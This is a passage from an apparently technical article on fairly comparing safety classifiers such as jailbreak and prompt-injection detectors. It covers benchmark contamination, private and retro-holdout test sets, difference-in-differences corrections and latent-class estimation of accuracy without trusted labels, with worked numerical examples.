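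They suspect that the normal approximation behind the formula breaks down in small samples and that their significance test was too cautious, but they did not separate the two causes. Simulating the actual test on scores from known items worked better. It produced plans for eight of the nine audits, with power between 79% and 92%, and gave no sample size for the ninth. The 500 prompts in the running example are well above the sizes at which the formula failed, so 56% is a reasonable rough guide. However, all of these audits used token likelihoods, and a test based on labels may behave differently.

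Shihab and colleagues also derived a lower limit on the overlap that holds with 95% confidence whatever the distribution of the scores. Confirming an overlap of 10% to 20% with this method would require between about 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group. In their audits, the limit was never above zero.

### Where would the clean controls come from?

The formula assumes that the evaluator already knows how unseen items score. In practice, this has to be estimated from clean controls, items known to be absent from training and otherwise like the test items. With *n* controls, the evaluator should replace *m* in the formula with

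1 / (1/*m* + 1/*n*).

With 500 test prompts and 500 controls, this comes to 250, and the smallest detectable overlap rises from 56% to 79%. With only 250 controls, the smallest detectable overlap is 96%.

The controls must also match the test items closely, or a difference in content will look like exposure, as it did in LLM Dataset Inference with MMLU and DROP. One check is to train a separate classifier to tell controls from test items using only their text. It should do no better than chance. When Shihab and colleagues took seen and unseen texts from different sources, such a classifier had an AUC of about 0.95, so a membership test could have appeared to work very well on those texts without detecting any memorization. Randomly splitting a single source in half largely solved the problem.

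An outsider can rarely divide a source this way. The vendor may have downloaded both halves, and only the vendor knows which prompts it used. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that external auditors of closed models generally lack matched controls, and that without them an auditor must make further assumptions to estimate either the efficacy of a test or the amount of overlap.

If an evaluator had clean controls, meaning suitable prompts that the vendor has never seen, the plain catch rate would be a better test for overlap than many of the more elaborate ones. Suppose the closed classifier catches 80% of unseen harmful prompts and all of those it trained on. The difference is 0.2 and the standard deviation for unseen prompts is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so the efficacy is 0.5. With 500 benchmark prompts and 500 controls, the evaluator could detect an overlap of about 31%, which is below the 40%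 that would cancel the lead. But the evaluator could also run both classifiers on the 500 controls and see directly which catches more.

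## Can newly written test items settle the matter?

Newly written test items can show which classifier catches more of the prompts that neither has trained on, which is what a customer most needs to know. If a closed classifier scores lower on them than on an old benchmark, the reason is less clear, because the new prompts may be harder as well as unseen. How much the new items can settle depends on their source.

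### Four ways to obtain new items

The simplest way to get test items the classifier hasn't trained on is to collect prompts that first appeared after the vendor last updated it. A jailbreak first posted in November can't have been in the training data of a version released in October. This works only if the evaluator knows which version the service is running. Even then, Angulo and colleagues point out that a newly written item can follow a template common in the training data, such as a well-known role-play jailbreak with the names changed.

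Another option is a test set that its creators never publish. Lakera keeps the items of its Prompt Injection Test (PINT) private so that developers can't train on them. The first version has 3,007 English inputs, including attacks, harmless text that resembles attacks, genuine chat messages and public documents. Lakera promises never to train its own product, Lakera Guard, directly on any of them. But some of the attacks come from public datasets, which rival vendors may have used for training. Others come from Lakera's own attack database, and the promise doesn't cover the rest of that database. Lakera reports scores of 98.1% for Lakera Guard, 92.8% for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and 91.6% for ProtectAI v2. If Lakera Guard was trained on other attacks from the same database, that could explain part of its lead.

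A private set also becomes less private over time. Lakera invites researchers and other vendors to ask for access, and its *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* mentions a way to issue updated versions if developers start to overfit to the test. Keeping items secret doesn't help if their source material is public. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical benchmark written from published case reports. Similarly, a vendor could have trained on the blog posts that someone used to write a private set of jailbreaks. When only part of a benchmark is private, a smaller private part also gives a noisier score, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes. Holding back 100 of 500 prompts makes the margin of error about 2.2 times as wide as using all 500.

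Evaluators can also build a twin of an existing benchmark. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, did this for part of TruthfulQA, a public test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. They call such a twin a retro-holdout. They wrote the new questions without any help from language models, then checked the twin in four ways:

- Three language models whose training data predated TruthfulQA had to find the two sets about equally difficult.
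- A classifier fine-tuned to tell old questions from new ones had to do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time.
- People who saw two old questions and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% by chance.
- The questions within each set had to resemble one another in meaning to a similar degree.

The twin passed all four checks. Haimes and colleagues then ran 20 newer models on both sets, and some scored as much as 16 points higher on the original. GPT-4's gap was 11.1 points and Mistral 7B's was 8.5.

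Of the four designs, a twin does the most to rule out a difference in difficulty. But passing the checks doesn't prove that the two sets are equally difficult. For two of the three older models, the uncertainty in the difficulty comparison was 7 to 8 points, nearly as large as Mistral's gap. The checks are still worth running, because even a careful imitation can fail them, as GSM1k did. Other researchers wrote that set to mirror the mathematics benchmark GSM8k.

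Some benchmarks cannot be rebuilt. TruthfulQA's creators made one portion harder by discarding questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so Haimes and colleagues could not repeat the selection and left the portion out. The same problem would arise with jailbreaks chosen because they defeated a model that its developer has since withdrawn. A twin is also reliable only for models whose training data predates its publication, which for parts of the TruthfulQA twin was January 1, 2024.

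The easiest option is to paraphrase the old items, which tests whether the classifier depends on their exact wording. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the kinds of change before scoring, such as new names or an added irrelevant clause, then reporting the scores on the old and paraphrased items with their margins of error. A steady score doesn't rule out training on the test set, because a classifier that memorized the old items may still recognize them when reworded. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a model with 13 billion parameters to GPT-4's level. A drop doesn't prove that the classifier trained on the test set either, since rewording can weaken an attack or make a harmful request less clearly harmful. People should therefore relabel the paraphrases.

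### Why doesn't a drop prove overlap?

*GuardNet* describes one test as overlapping with public data and another as unseen. It reports that ProtectAI v2, an open detector, had an F1 of 1.000 on the first and 0.000 on the second, and infers that the detector had memorised attacks.

The details do not fit that account well. A language model wrote the 50 private prompts in the first test, so the detector could have memorised only the public attacks they resemble. The second test is JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark of 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, although *GuardNet* says the benchmark's attacks appeared after the detector's release.

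The collapse more likely happened because the harmful items in JBB-Behaviors are plain requests for harmful help, which ProtectAI v2 was not built to detect. Fomin describes ProtectAI v2 as a dedicated prompt-injection detector and found that it flagged none of the 920 harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, even though both lists are public. On the same collection of datasets, it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and 100% of attempts to extract a secret password, while flagging 4.2% of benign prompts. Memorising public attacks also would not easily explain its scores of 91.6% on the private PINT set and 93.6% on Akhi's harder test.

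A mismatch in purpose doesn't excuse every failure. ProtectAI v2 caught only 8% of the indirect injections in Fomin's data, which a prompt-injection detector is supposed to catch.

The score of zero is itself doubtful. *GuardNet* presents it as the best F1 that ProtectAI v2 could reach at any threshold. But a detector that flags everything on a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts has a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 50%, so its F1 is

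2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667.

The best F1 can't be lower than that. The zero probably comes from a single strict threshold, at which the detector flagged 1% of benign prompts and no harmful ones. Its AUC of 0.600 means its scores still separated harmful from benign prompts slightly better than chance.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* found that ten open guardrails all scored lower on new prompts than on public ones. But only 145 prompts were new, and 135 of them were harmful, so any model that seldom flags anything would have scored poorly on them.

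### Using the in-house detector as a yardstick

An evaluator can estimate how much harder the new items are by running a detector that trained on neither set. Suppose the evaluator in the running example writes 500 new harmful prompts and 500 new benign ones, and both classifiers again flag 5% of the benign prompts. Their sensitivities are as follows.

| | Old benchmark | New prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
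| Closed classifier | 88% | 74% | 14 points |
| In-house detector | 80% | 72% | 8 points |

The in-house detector had no overlap to lose, so its 8-point drop measures the extra difficulty of the new prompts. If they are harder for the closed classifier by the same amount, difficulty accounts for 8 of its 14 points and overlap for the rest:

(88% − 74%) − (80% − 72%) = 14 − 8 = 6 points.

Economists call this method difference in differences. The result equals the change in the closed classifier's lead, which fell from 8 points on the old benchmark to 2 points on the new prompts. Without the overlap, the closed classifier would have scored about 82% on the old benchmark.

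The remaining 2-point lead may be due to chance. On the new harmful prompts, the paired results might be these.

| | Closed classifier catches | Closed classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house detector catches | 330 | 30 | 360 |
| In-house detector misses | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Total | 370 | 130 | 500 |

McNemar's statistic is

χ² = (40 − 30)² / (40 + 30) = 100 / 70 = 1.43,

well below the 3.84 needed for significance. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about −1 to 5 points, so the in-house detector could be slightly better. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true 2-point lead with the same rate of disagreement, the evaluator would need about 2,700 new harmful prompts. For many customers, knowing that the two systems are close is enough to let price, speed or privacy decide.

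The 6-point estimate is also imprecise because it combines the sampling errors of two leads. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, so overlap may account for most of the old lead or very little of it.

The estimate also doesn't separate overlap from other advantages that exist only on the old benchmark. The vendor may have trained on the benchmark's training split, or the benchmark's creators may have copied some labels from the closed classifier. Either advantage would disappear on new prompts with independent labels, so the calculation would count it as overlap. The distinction matters to someone who wants to accuse the vendor of training on the test set, but a customer choosing a classifier can ignore it because none of these advantages carries over to other material.

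### When are new items not equally hard for both?

The correction depends on the assumption that the new prompts are harder for both classifiers by the same amount. Spectrum effects can break it. In the earlier example with two kinds of harmful prompt, the closed classifier caught 98% of overt prompts and 50% of disguised ones, while the in-house detector caught 85% and 75%. Neither had trained on the test. Suppose that 80% of the old harmful prompts are overt but only 60% of the new ones are. The closed classifier's sensitivity falls from 88.4% to 78.8%, and the in-house detector's from 83.0% to 81.0%. Difference in differences then gives

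9.6 − 2.0 = 7.6 points

of "overlap" where there is none. Comparing the two sets separately for each kind of prompt would reveal the mistake, because neither classifier's catch rate has changed within either kind. People who write new attacks tend to make them subtler than the old ones, so this error is a realistic risk.

The in-house detector's drop may also overstate how much harder the new prompts are. If the detector trained on the old benchmark's training split, part of its drop comes from losing the advantage of being tested on data from the same source. If that accounts for 4 of its 8 points, the new prompts are only 4 points harder, and the estimate for overlap rises from 6 points to 10. The evaluator should therefore use a version of the detector trained without any data from the old benchmark's source, as in leave-one-dataset-out testing.

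How the evaluator selects the new prompts matters too. If the in-house team tries out drafts on both systems and keeps those that fool the closed classifier, the closed classifier will do worse on them whether or not the vendor trained on the old benchmark. TruthfulQA shows this effect, with GPT-3 models doing significantly better on the questions that had not been filtered against GPT-3. The prompt writers should work without access to either classifier, and preferably not be the people who built the in-house detector.

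Even with a fair yardstick, the estimate depends on what "the same amount" means. The calculation above assumes equal drops in percentage points. One could instead assume that the new prompts multiply both classifiers' miss rates by the same factor. The in-house detector's miss rate rose from 20% to 28%, a factor of 1.4, so the closed classifier's 26% miss rate on new prompts would correspond to 18.6% on the old benchmark without overlap. That is a sensitivity of 81.4%, which makes the estimate 6.6 points. The choice makes little difference here because the two classifiers have similar scores, but it could matter a great deal if one caught 95% of the old prompts and the other 60%.

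The best way to check the assumption is to test a second model that never trained on the test set. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, an audit of public brain scans used to train and test tumour classifiers. In the most widely used collection, 460 of the 1,600 test images had a near-copy in the training data. To find out whether those 460 were easier than the other 1,140 for models that had never trained on the collection, they ran two general image-and-text models on both groups. BiomedCLIP, which specialises in medical images, was 3.5 points more accurate on the copied images, while CLIP was 10.1 points less accurate on them. Because the two models disagreed about which group was harder, Vangala and colleagues abandoned the correction instead of picking the model that suited their conclusion.

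An evaluator could likewise run two or three clean detectors of different designs. If a second one in the running example fell from 78% to 66%, the estimate would be 12 points for extra difficulty and only 2 for overlap. The evaluator should then report a range of 2 to 6 points for overlap, with its sampling error. If the detectors disagreed as badly as the two yardsticks in the brain-scan audit, no correction would be credible, and the evaluator would have to rely on the direct comparison of results on new prompts.

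### Is it enough to remove duplicates?

Writing new prompts is expensive, so an evaluator might prefer to delete every item in the old benchmark that appears in well-known public training sets and see whether the closed classifier's score falls. A steady score would not show that the classifier hadn't trained on the test set, as the brain-scan audit illustrates.

Vangala and colleagues trained nine kinds of neural network on the collection's training images, then tested them with and without the 460 copied images. Removing the copies raised balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the classes) by less than one point on average. The best network scored 95.0% both times. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the benchmark was sound.

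The collection had two other leaks. Of the 201 test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to their original source, 192 came from patients who had another image in the training data. The collection's creators had taken the healthy scans from one source and the tumours from others, so a file's format was a clue to the diagnosis. A simple classifier given only details such as file size and image dimensions distinguished tumours from healthy scans with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used network, reached 96.7% using the images themselves. Networks aren't given file details, but the sources may also differ in ways that are visible in the images.

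The result doesn't show that copies are harmless in general. The networks made only 12 passes over the training data, with random changes to the images that discourage memorisation, and the copied images may have been harder than the rest. But safety benchmarks can leak in the same ways, through prompts built from one jailbreak template and sources that reveal the label. Searching for duplicates removes neither kind of leak.

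Duplicate searches can also remove too much. A standard image-matching method flagged 93% of the test images in a collection of chest X-rays where more careful methods found no copies, because chest X-rays look broadly alike. A loose text search could similarly flag distinct harmful requests as copies because they share a stock opening. A second public benchmark may also be less independent than it looks. Researchers had used another brain-scan collection for supposedly external tests, but about 83% of its images were already in the first. After removing the shared images, Vangala and colleagues had 559 left of 3,264.

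### Can testing reveal private items to the vendor?

To test a closed classifier on private prompts, the evaluator has to send them to the vendor. Angulo and colleagues warn that a private set protects against direct exposure only while it stays isolated. A vendor that stores customers' inputs could later train on them, and OpenAI trained its omni-moderation model partly on production data. The evaluator doesn't send the labels, but the vendor's staff or another model could supply them. A burst of several hundred attacks from one account might also attract the vendor's attention.

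The first run is still a fair test because the vendor can't have trained that version on prompts it had not yet received, but it could train the next version on them. Before the first run, the evaluator should check whether the contract lets the vendor keep or train on inputs, and whether it allows adversarial testing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* left out commercial services because their terms restricted such tests. The evaluator should send all the prompts in one short session and record the version and date.

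Haimes and colleagues suggest that benchmark creators hold back part of their data, regularly compare scores on the public and private parts, and retire the benchmark once the gap becomes significant. An evaluator can adapt this to test for leakage through the interface. For example, they could write 1,000 harmful prompts, choose 500 at random, and send only those to the service in January. In July, after the vendor has released a new version, they would send all 1,000. Because the split is random, the two halves should differ in difficulty only by chance, so the evaluator doesn't need a separate measure of difficulty. With a catch rate of about 75%, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than 5 or 6 points. If the new version catches 85% of the January prompts and 75% of the others, the vendor has very probably trained on the January prompts or on something derived from them.

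A smaller gap would be less informative. If both halves contain prompts built from the same templates, training on the January half would also raise the score on the other half and hide part of the effect. The evaluator can reduce this problem by keeping all prompts from the same template in one half, though this widens the margin of error. After July the vendor has received all 1,000 prompts, so testing a later version requires new prompts.

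## Can accuracy be estimated without trusting the labels?

Newly written prompts also need labels, and the people or language models that label them make mistakes. Medical researchers have the same problem when no test for a disease is perfect. One solution is latent-class analysis, which estimates the error rates of several imperfect tests from how often the tests agree. Walter and Irwig explain in a review of these methods that the classes are called "latent", or unobserved, because nobody knows which patients truly have the disease. For safety classifiers, the two unobserved classes are harmful and benign prompts.

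An evaluator could in principle use this method to compare an in-house detector with a closed classifier on unlabelled prompts. But the standard version assumes that the classifiers err independently, and overlap between training data and a benchmark can break that assumption.

### Two classifiers and two streams of prompts

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that two tests can be enough to estimate accuracy without trusted labels if researchers give both to two populations with different rates of the disease. Each person tests positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. The shares of people in these four groups add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent figures, six in total. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the prevalence in each population (the share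 of people who have the disease).

Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, list the three assumptions behind the method:

- The populations have different prevalences.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations.
- The tests are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true condition is known, one test's result says nothing about the other's.

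For example, an evaluator might run both classifiers on two unlabelled streams of prompts.

| | Stream A | Stream B |
|---|---|---|
| In-house detector flags | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| Closed classifier flags | 46.5% | 13.3% |
| Both flag | 35.3% | 7.3% |

Let *J* be a classifier's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, a measure known as Youden's *J*, and let π be the prevalence of harmful prompts in a stream. Two relationships connect the table to the unknowns:

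difference in a classifier's flag rates = (π<sub>A</sub> − π<sub>B</sub>) × *J*

excess agreement within a stream = π(1 − π) × *J*₁ × *J*₂.

Excess agreement is the share of prompts that both classifiers flag, minus the share they would both flag if their verdicts were unrelated. It is 35.3% − 42.5% × 46.5%, or about 15.6%, in stream A and about 5.6% in stream B. The flag rates differ between streams by 30.0 points for the in-house detector and 33.2 points for the closed classifier. If stream A has a higher share of harmful prompts than stream B, the only prevalences that fit all these figures are 50% in A and 10% in B. Dividing each difference in flag rates by the 0.4 difference in prevalence gives a *J* of 0.300/0.4 = 0.75 for the in-house detector and 0.332/0.4 = 0.83 for the closed classifier. Without labels, the formulas recover the running example's sensitivities of 80% and 88% and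 its false-positive rate of 5% for both classifiers.

Overlap can break the assumption of equal error rates. Suppose stream A is a public benchmark that the vendor trained on and stream B is new traffic. The closed classifier catches 88% of harmful prompts in the benchmark but only 80% in the traffic, and the in-house detector catches 80% in both. The same formulas give the closed classifier a sensitivity of 89%, above even its inflated benchmark score. They also raise the in-house detector's estimated false-positive rate from 5% to 5.9%.

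### Three classifiers, or many annotators

With three tests, one population is enough. The eight possible patterns of results give seven independent frequencies, which match the number of unknowns: one prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for this case. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, use the same approach for three language models that judge whether an AI agent has completed its task.

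Dawid and Skene published a closely related method for human observers in 1979, and researchers still use it to combine annotators' labels. It can start from a majority vote, estimate how often each annotator departs from it, and then recalculate the probability that each item is harmful, giving more weight to the reliable annotators. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. For example, two annotators who are each right 70% of the time might mark a prompt harmful, while a third who is right 95% of the time marks it benign. If harmful and benign prompts are equally common, the odds that it is harmful are

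(0.7/0.3)² × (0.05/0.95) = 0.29,

or a probability of about 22%. A majority vote would have labelled the prompt harmful.

### What if two of them make the same mistakes?

Conditional independence allows these methods to treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. If two classifiers agree for a reason other than accuracy, they will look more accurate than they are.

Take three classifiers that are each right on 80% of harmful and 80% of benign prompts, in a set with equal numbers of both. Two of them make identical errors, and the third makes its errors independently. The identical pair always agree, which independent classifiers could do only if they never made a mistake, so the latent-class estimate of their accuracy is 100%. The third classifier agrees with them when all three are right or all three are wrong, which happens on

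0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of prompts, and its estimated accuracy is therefore 68%. These wrong estimates fit the data perfectly. With seven figures and seven unknowns, there is no information left over to expose the mistake.

An evaluator might try to allow for bad labels by using the benchmark's labels as one of the three tests in a latent-class analysis, alongside the closed classifier and the in-house detector. Suppose 90% of the labels are correct and each classifier is right on 80% of new items. If all the errors are independent, each classifier matches the labels on 74% of items, and the analysis correctly raises both accuracy estimates to 80%.

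Now suppose that the vendor trained on a random 40% of the benchmark and that its classifier memorised those labels, including the wrong ones.

| | True accuracy on unseen items | Agreement with the labels | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark labels | 90% | | 95.0% |
| Closed classifier | 80% | 84.4% | 88.2% |
| In-house detector | 80% | 74.0% | 76.7% |

The classifiers are equally good on unseen items, but scoring them against the labels gives the closed classifier a 10.4-point lead, and latent-class analysis increases that lead to 11.5 points. The closed classifier has memorised labels, so it agrees with the benchmark unusually often, and the method counts that agreement as evidence that both are accurate. Labels copied from the closed classifier, the incorporation bias described earlier, would have a similar effect.

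Classifiers can also share errors without any overlap, because some prompts are hard for all of them. In the running example, 370 of the 500 harmful prompts were caught by both classifiers, compared with about 352 if their errors were independent. If their errors on harmful prompts in streams A and B were correlated to the same degree, the Hui-Walter formulas would estimate the sensitivities at 84% and 93% instead of 80% and 88%. The closed classifier's lead would barely change, from 8 points to 8.5, but both sensitivity estimates would be too high.

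### Can the data reveal the shared errors?

With four or more tests, the data provide more figures than the model has unknowns, so researchers can check whether the independence model fits. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) tested the usual checks on 504,000 simulated datasets. Each dataset had four tests, and only tests 1 and 2 were related, and only in people with the disease. The independence model typically overstated the sensitivity of those two tests, with a median error of 9.4 points. A common check compares the observed correlation between each pair of tests with the one the model predicts. It flagged the related pair in 12.1% of datasets, but flagged tests 3 and 4, which were unrelated, in 64.9%.

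One of their settings shows how this happens. All four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of people, and every other pair agreed on 82%. The fitted model overstated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2, which brought its predicted agreement for that pair to 86%. This fit also required understating the specificity of tests 3 and 4, so the model predicted that they would agree on only 79% of people, not 82%. The check therefore found a discrepancy between tests 3 and 4. If an evaluator entered the benchmark's labels, a closed classifier that had memorised them and two in-house detectors as the four tests, the same check could wrongly suggest that the in-house detectors were the related pair.

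More data made the intervals less reliable. With 5,000 people in each dataset, the 95% intervals for the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 contained the true values only about 5% of the time, because they had narrowed around the wrong values. The method did much better in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were far more accurate than the related pair. In one of these, the estimates had no bias on average and the check identified the right pair every time.

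Another option is a model that allows for related errors, but the evaluator then has to decide which errors are related and how. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd (2004) found in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that the estimated error rates depend on this choice, and that it is nearly impossible to tell from the data which choice is right.

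Later simulations support the warning. Schoneberg and colleagues started their algorithm from different initial guesses and reached very different error rates that fitted the data equally well. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, found that the independence model did badly with most kinds of dependence. The latent trait model, a popular alternative that attributes all shared errors to one hidden property of each patient, such as disease severity, sometimes did even worse. A more flexible model that estimates a separate correlation for each pair of tests did best overall.

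*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) found that models that included the correct relationships between tests were much less biased than the independence model. The researchers also tried including every possible relationship and having the software shrink the unnecessary ones towards zero. Only 78% of those analyses converged on a stable answer in the most complex setting, where four of five tests were related among both sick and healthy people. An outside evaluator would have to guess whether a vendor's classifier learned the benchmark's labels, though the vendor might know.

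Accuracy is also harder to estimate when the condition is rare. In a simulation by Schoneberg and colleagues with a prevalence of 3%, the independence model estimated one test's sensitivity at 13% when it was 90%. Harmful messages may be at least as rare in a company's ordinary traffic.

### Is a wrong model still better than imperfect labels?

In some medical settings, accuracy is estimated without trusting the labels. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated groups of 500 people who each had a laboratory culture and four blood tests. The culture typically detected only 65% of infections. Analyses that treated the culture as perfect understated the specificity of the blood tests by 10 to 20 percentage points, and their 95% intervals never contained the true values.

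The independence model did much better, even when its assumption was false because the blood tests shared errors in infected people. Its estimates of sensitivity were almost unbiased, and about 95% of its intervals for the blood tests' specificity contained the true value. It failed mainly on the culture's specificity, where only 8% of its intervals contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

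That conclusion may not apply to a contaminated benchmark. Their reference test missed about a third of infections, so almost any correction for its errors would have helped, whereas the labels in the example above were 90% correct. Their reference test also made its errors independently of the other tests. A classifier that has memorised a benchmark repeats the errors in its labels, and in the example this led the independence model to exaggerate the false lead.

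### Does it help to ask the same model ten times?

If an evaluator labels prompts by querying a language model repeatedly and treats the answers as separate tests, those tests will be far from independent, even though the answers will often vary.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models. The task was to decide whether a response to a reasoning question gave the correct answer, and each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts. They measured the correlation ρ between two judgments of the same item by the same model, among items with the same true label. The number of independent judgments that *N* repeated ones are worth is

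*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0.8, ten judgments are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent ones, and no number of repetitions could be worth more than 1/0.8 = 1.25. On the balanced part of their benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A service that always returns the same label for the same prompt has a ρ of 1, so repeated queries add no information.

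The usual latent-class model for repeated judgments treats them like tosses of a coin whose bias depends only on the true label. Zhang and Martinez fitted this binomial model to 42 combinations of model, prompt and part of the benchmark. Its 95% interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value calculated from human labels. It also understated the total error rate, the sum of the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, in all 42 cases, by a median of 31 points. Under the binomial model, ten identical answers out of ten count as evidence of accuracy, even if they all repeat the same mistake.

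Their alternative is a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own coin. The coins' biases follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and one extra parameter represents ρ. On the balanced part of the benchmark, the model's intervals for the rate of wrong acceptances contained the human-label value in 90% of settings, though they were about twelve times as wide. The model generally needs at least five judgments per item, and it performs poorly when ρ is very high. In a simulation with ten judgments per item, a true total error rate of 25% and a ρ of 0.9, it understated the total error rate by about 19 points.

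### What can the verdicts show if any errors may be related?

Verdicts provide no information about how common harmful prompts are without an assumption about dependence. Chen and colleagues prove this for any number of language models and any number of repeated questions. The classifiers' verdicts could follow the same pattern on harmful and benign prompts, in which case the results would look the same whether 1% or 99% of the prompts were harmful. Assuming that harmful prompts receive at least as many flags as benign ones doesn't help, because the two patterns could still be the same.

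Reliable minimum figures for a classifier's accuracy do help. Suppose that a classifier flags half of a set of prompts, and that the evaluator knows its sensitivity is at least 80% and its specificity at least 90%. If more than 62.5% of the prompts were harmful, catching 80% of them would already produce flags on more than half of the set. At the other extreme, even if the classifier caught every harmful prompt and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would need a prevalence of at least 44% to flag half of the set. The general bounds are

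(*w* + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ prevalence ≤ *w* / *a*,

where *w* is the share of prompts flagged, *a* is the minimum sensitivity and *b* is the minimum specificity. They hold however the classifier's errors relate to those of any other classifier.

These bounds can be misleading if the minimum sensitivity comes from a benchmark that the vendor trained on. If the classifier catches only 70% of new harmful prompts, the upper bound should be 0.5/0.7 = 71%, and the evaluator who assumed a sensitivity of 80% would have set it too low.

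Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on 1,000 responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had also labelled each response, with sensitivities of 80%, 66% and 35%. GPT-4 flagged 56% of the responses. That figure and GPT-4's error rates limited the prevalence of toxic responses to between 50% and 71%, and adding the other two models didn't narrow the range. Allowing for sampling error in the models' sensitivities and specificities widened it to between 47% and 74%.

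In the same data, the three language models' errors were strongly correlated. All three missed the same 14.2% of toxic responses, compared with about 4.5% if their errors had been independent. They also wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of non-toxic responses, compared with about 0.3% for independent errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models share errors because they share training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment methods.

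They did not fit the three-test independence model, but the frequencies they published are enough to do so.

| | Experts' labels | Three-test independence model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are toxic | 65% | 51% |
| GPT-4's sensitivity | 80% | 97% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's sensitivity | 66% | 87% |
| Claude-2's sensitivity | 35% | 43% |

The independence model ranks the three models' sensitivities correctly but overstates all of them, and its prevalence estimate is off by 14 points. Sampling error is too small to explain that gap. The method treats most of the toxic responses that all three models missed as benign, so its sensitivity estimates leave out those misses.

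An evaluator should store each classifier's verdict on each response, not just how many classifiers flagged it. For the 1,000 responses, using only these counts widened the range to 35–73%. For another 28,194 responses, only the counts were available, and the range was 55–100%.

Two classifiers can sometimes be ranked even when their errors are dependent and their error rates can't be estimated. The difference between a classifier's flag rates in streams A and B equals the difference in prevalence times its *J*, however the two classifiers' errors are related. The closed classifier's flag rate changed by 33.2 points and the in-house detector's by 30.0, so the closed classifier has the higher *J*. With matched false-positive rates, it also has the higher sensitivity. This comparison requires each classifier to have the same error rates in both streams, so neither stream can contain material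 that the vendor trained on, and both must contain the same kinds of harmful and benign prompts. Such streams may be hard to find, because a product that attracts more attacks may also attract subtler ones.

### What does a small sample of expert labels add?

Expert labels on a random part of the data can make the assumptions about dependence matter much less. According to the NIH summary, Albert and Dodd found in follow-up work that having a gold-standard result for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

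Zhang and Martinez tested this by revealing the human labels for 10% of their items. In the 35 settings where the language model accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones, the average error in the estimated prevalence fell from 12 points to 3. They chose the labelled items so that the share of correct answers matched the full sample. A real evaluator could not do this, and a random 10% would help somewhat less. The extra labels did not improve the classification of individual unlabelled items.

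The sample can also correct an estimate directly, without a latent-class model. Ameur and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations with three automatic judges. As the judges' errors became more closely related, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. When humans labeled a random 10% of cases, the average error stayed at or below 1 point. They recommend a random human audit as the default when there is money for one.

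To compare two safety classifiers this way, an evaluator could collect 5,000 new prompts, have a language model label them all, and choose 500 at random for experts to check. Suppose that the classifiers disagree on 75 of the 500. The language model's labels favour the closed classifier on 50 of those prompts and the in-house detector on 25, which gives the closed classifier a 5-point lead in accuracy. The experts overturn ten of the labels that favoured the closed classifier, so the count becomes 40 to 35 and the lead shrinks to 1 point. The language model's labels therefore overstated the lead by 4 points in the sample. If they also give the closed classifier a 4-point lead on all 5,000 prompts, the corrected estimate is

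4 + (1 − 5) = 0 points.

The 95% margin of error is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.4 points for the experts' sample alone. The language model's labels make the estimate more precise, and the experts' labels remove the bias. The correction works even if the language model and the closed classifier share many errors, because it relies on the random choice of the 500 prompts, not on independent errors.

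As with the blind labelling described earlier, the experts need to judge only the 75 disagreements, and any mistakes they share with a classifier will go uncorrected.

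## What should a published comparison disclose?

Unless the evaluator explains how they ran the test, a customer reading a published comparison can't tell whether copied labels, mismatched thresholds or an unusual mix of prompts decided the result. Medical researchers have written checklists to deal with this problem, some to help readers judge how far bias could have affected a study and others to tell authors what to report.

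### Putting the medical questions to classifiers

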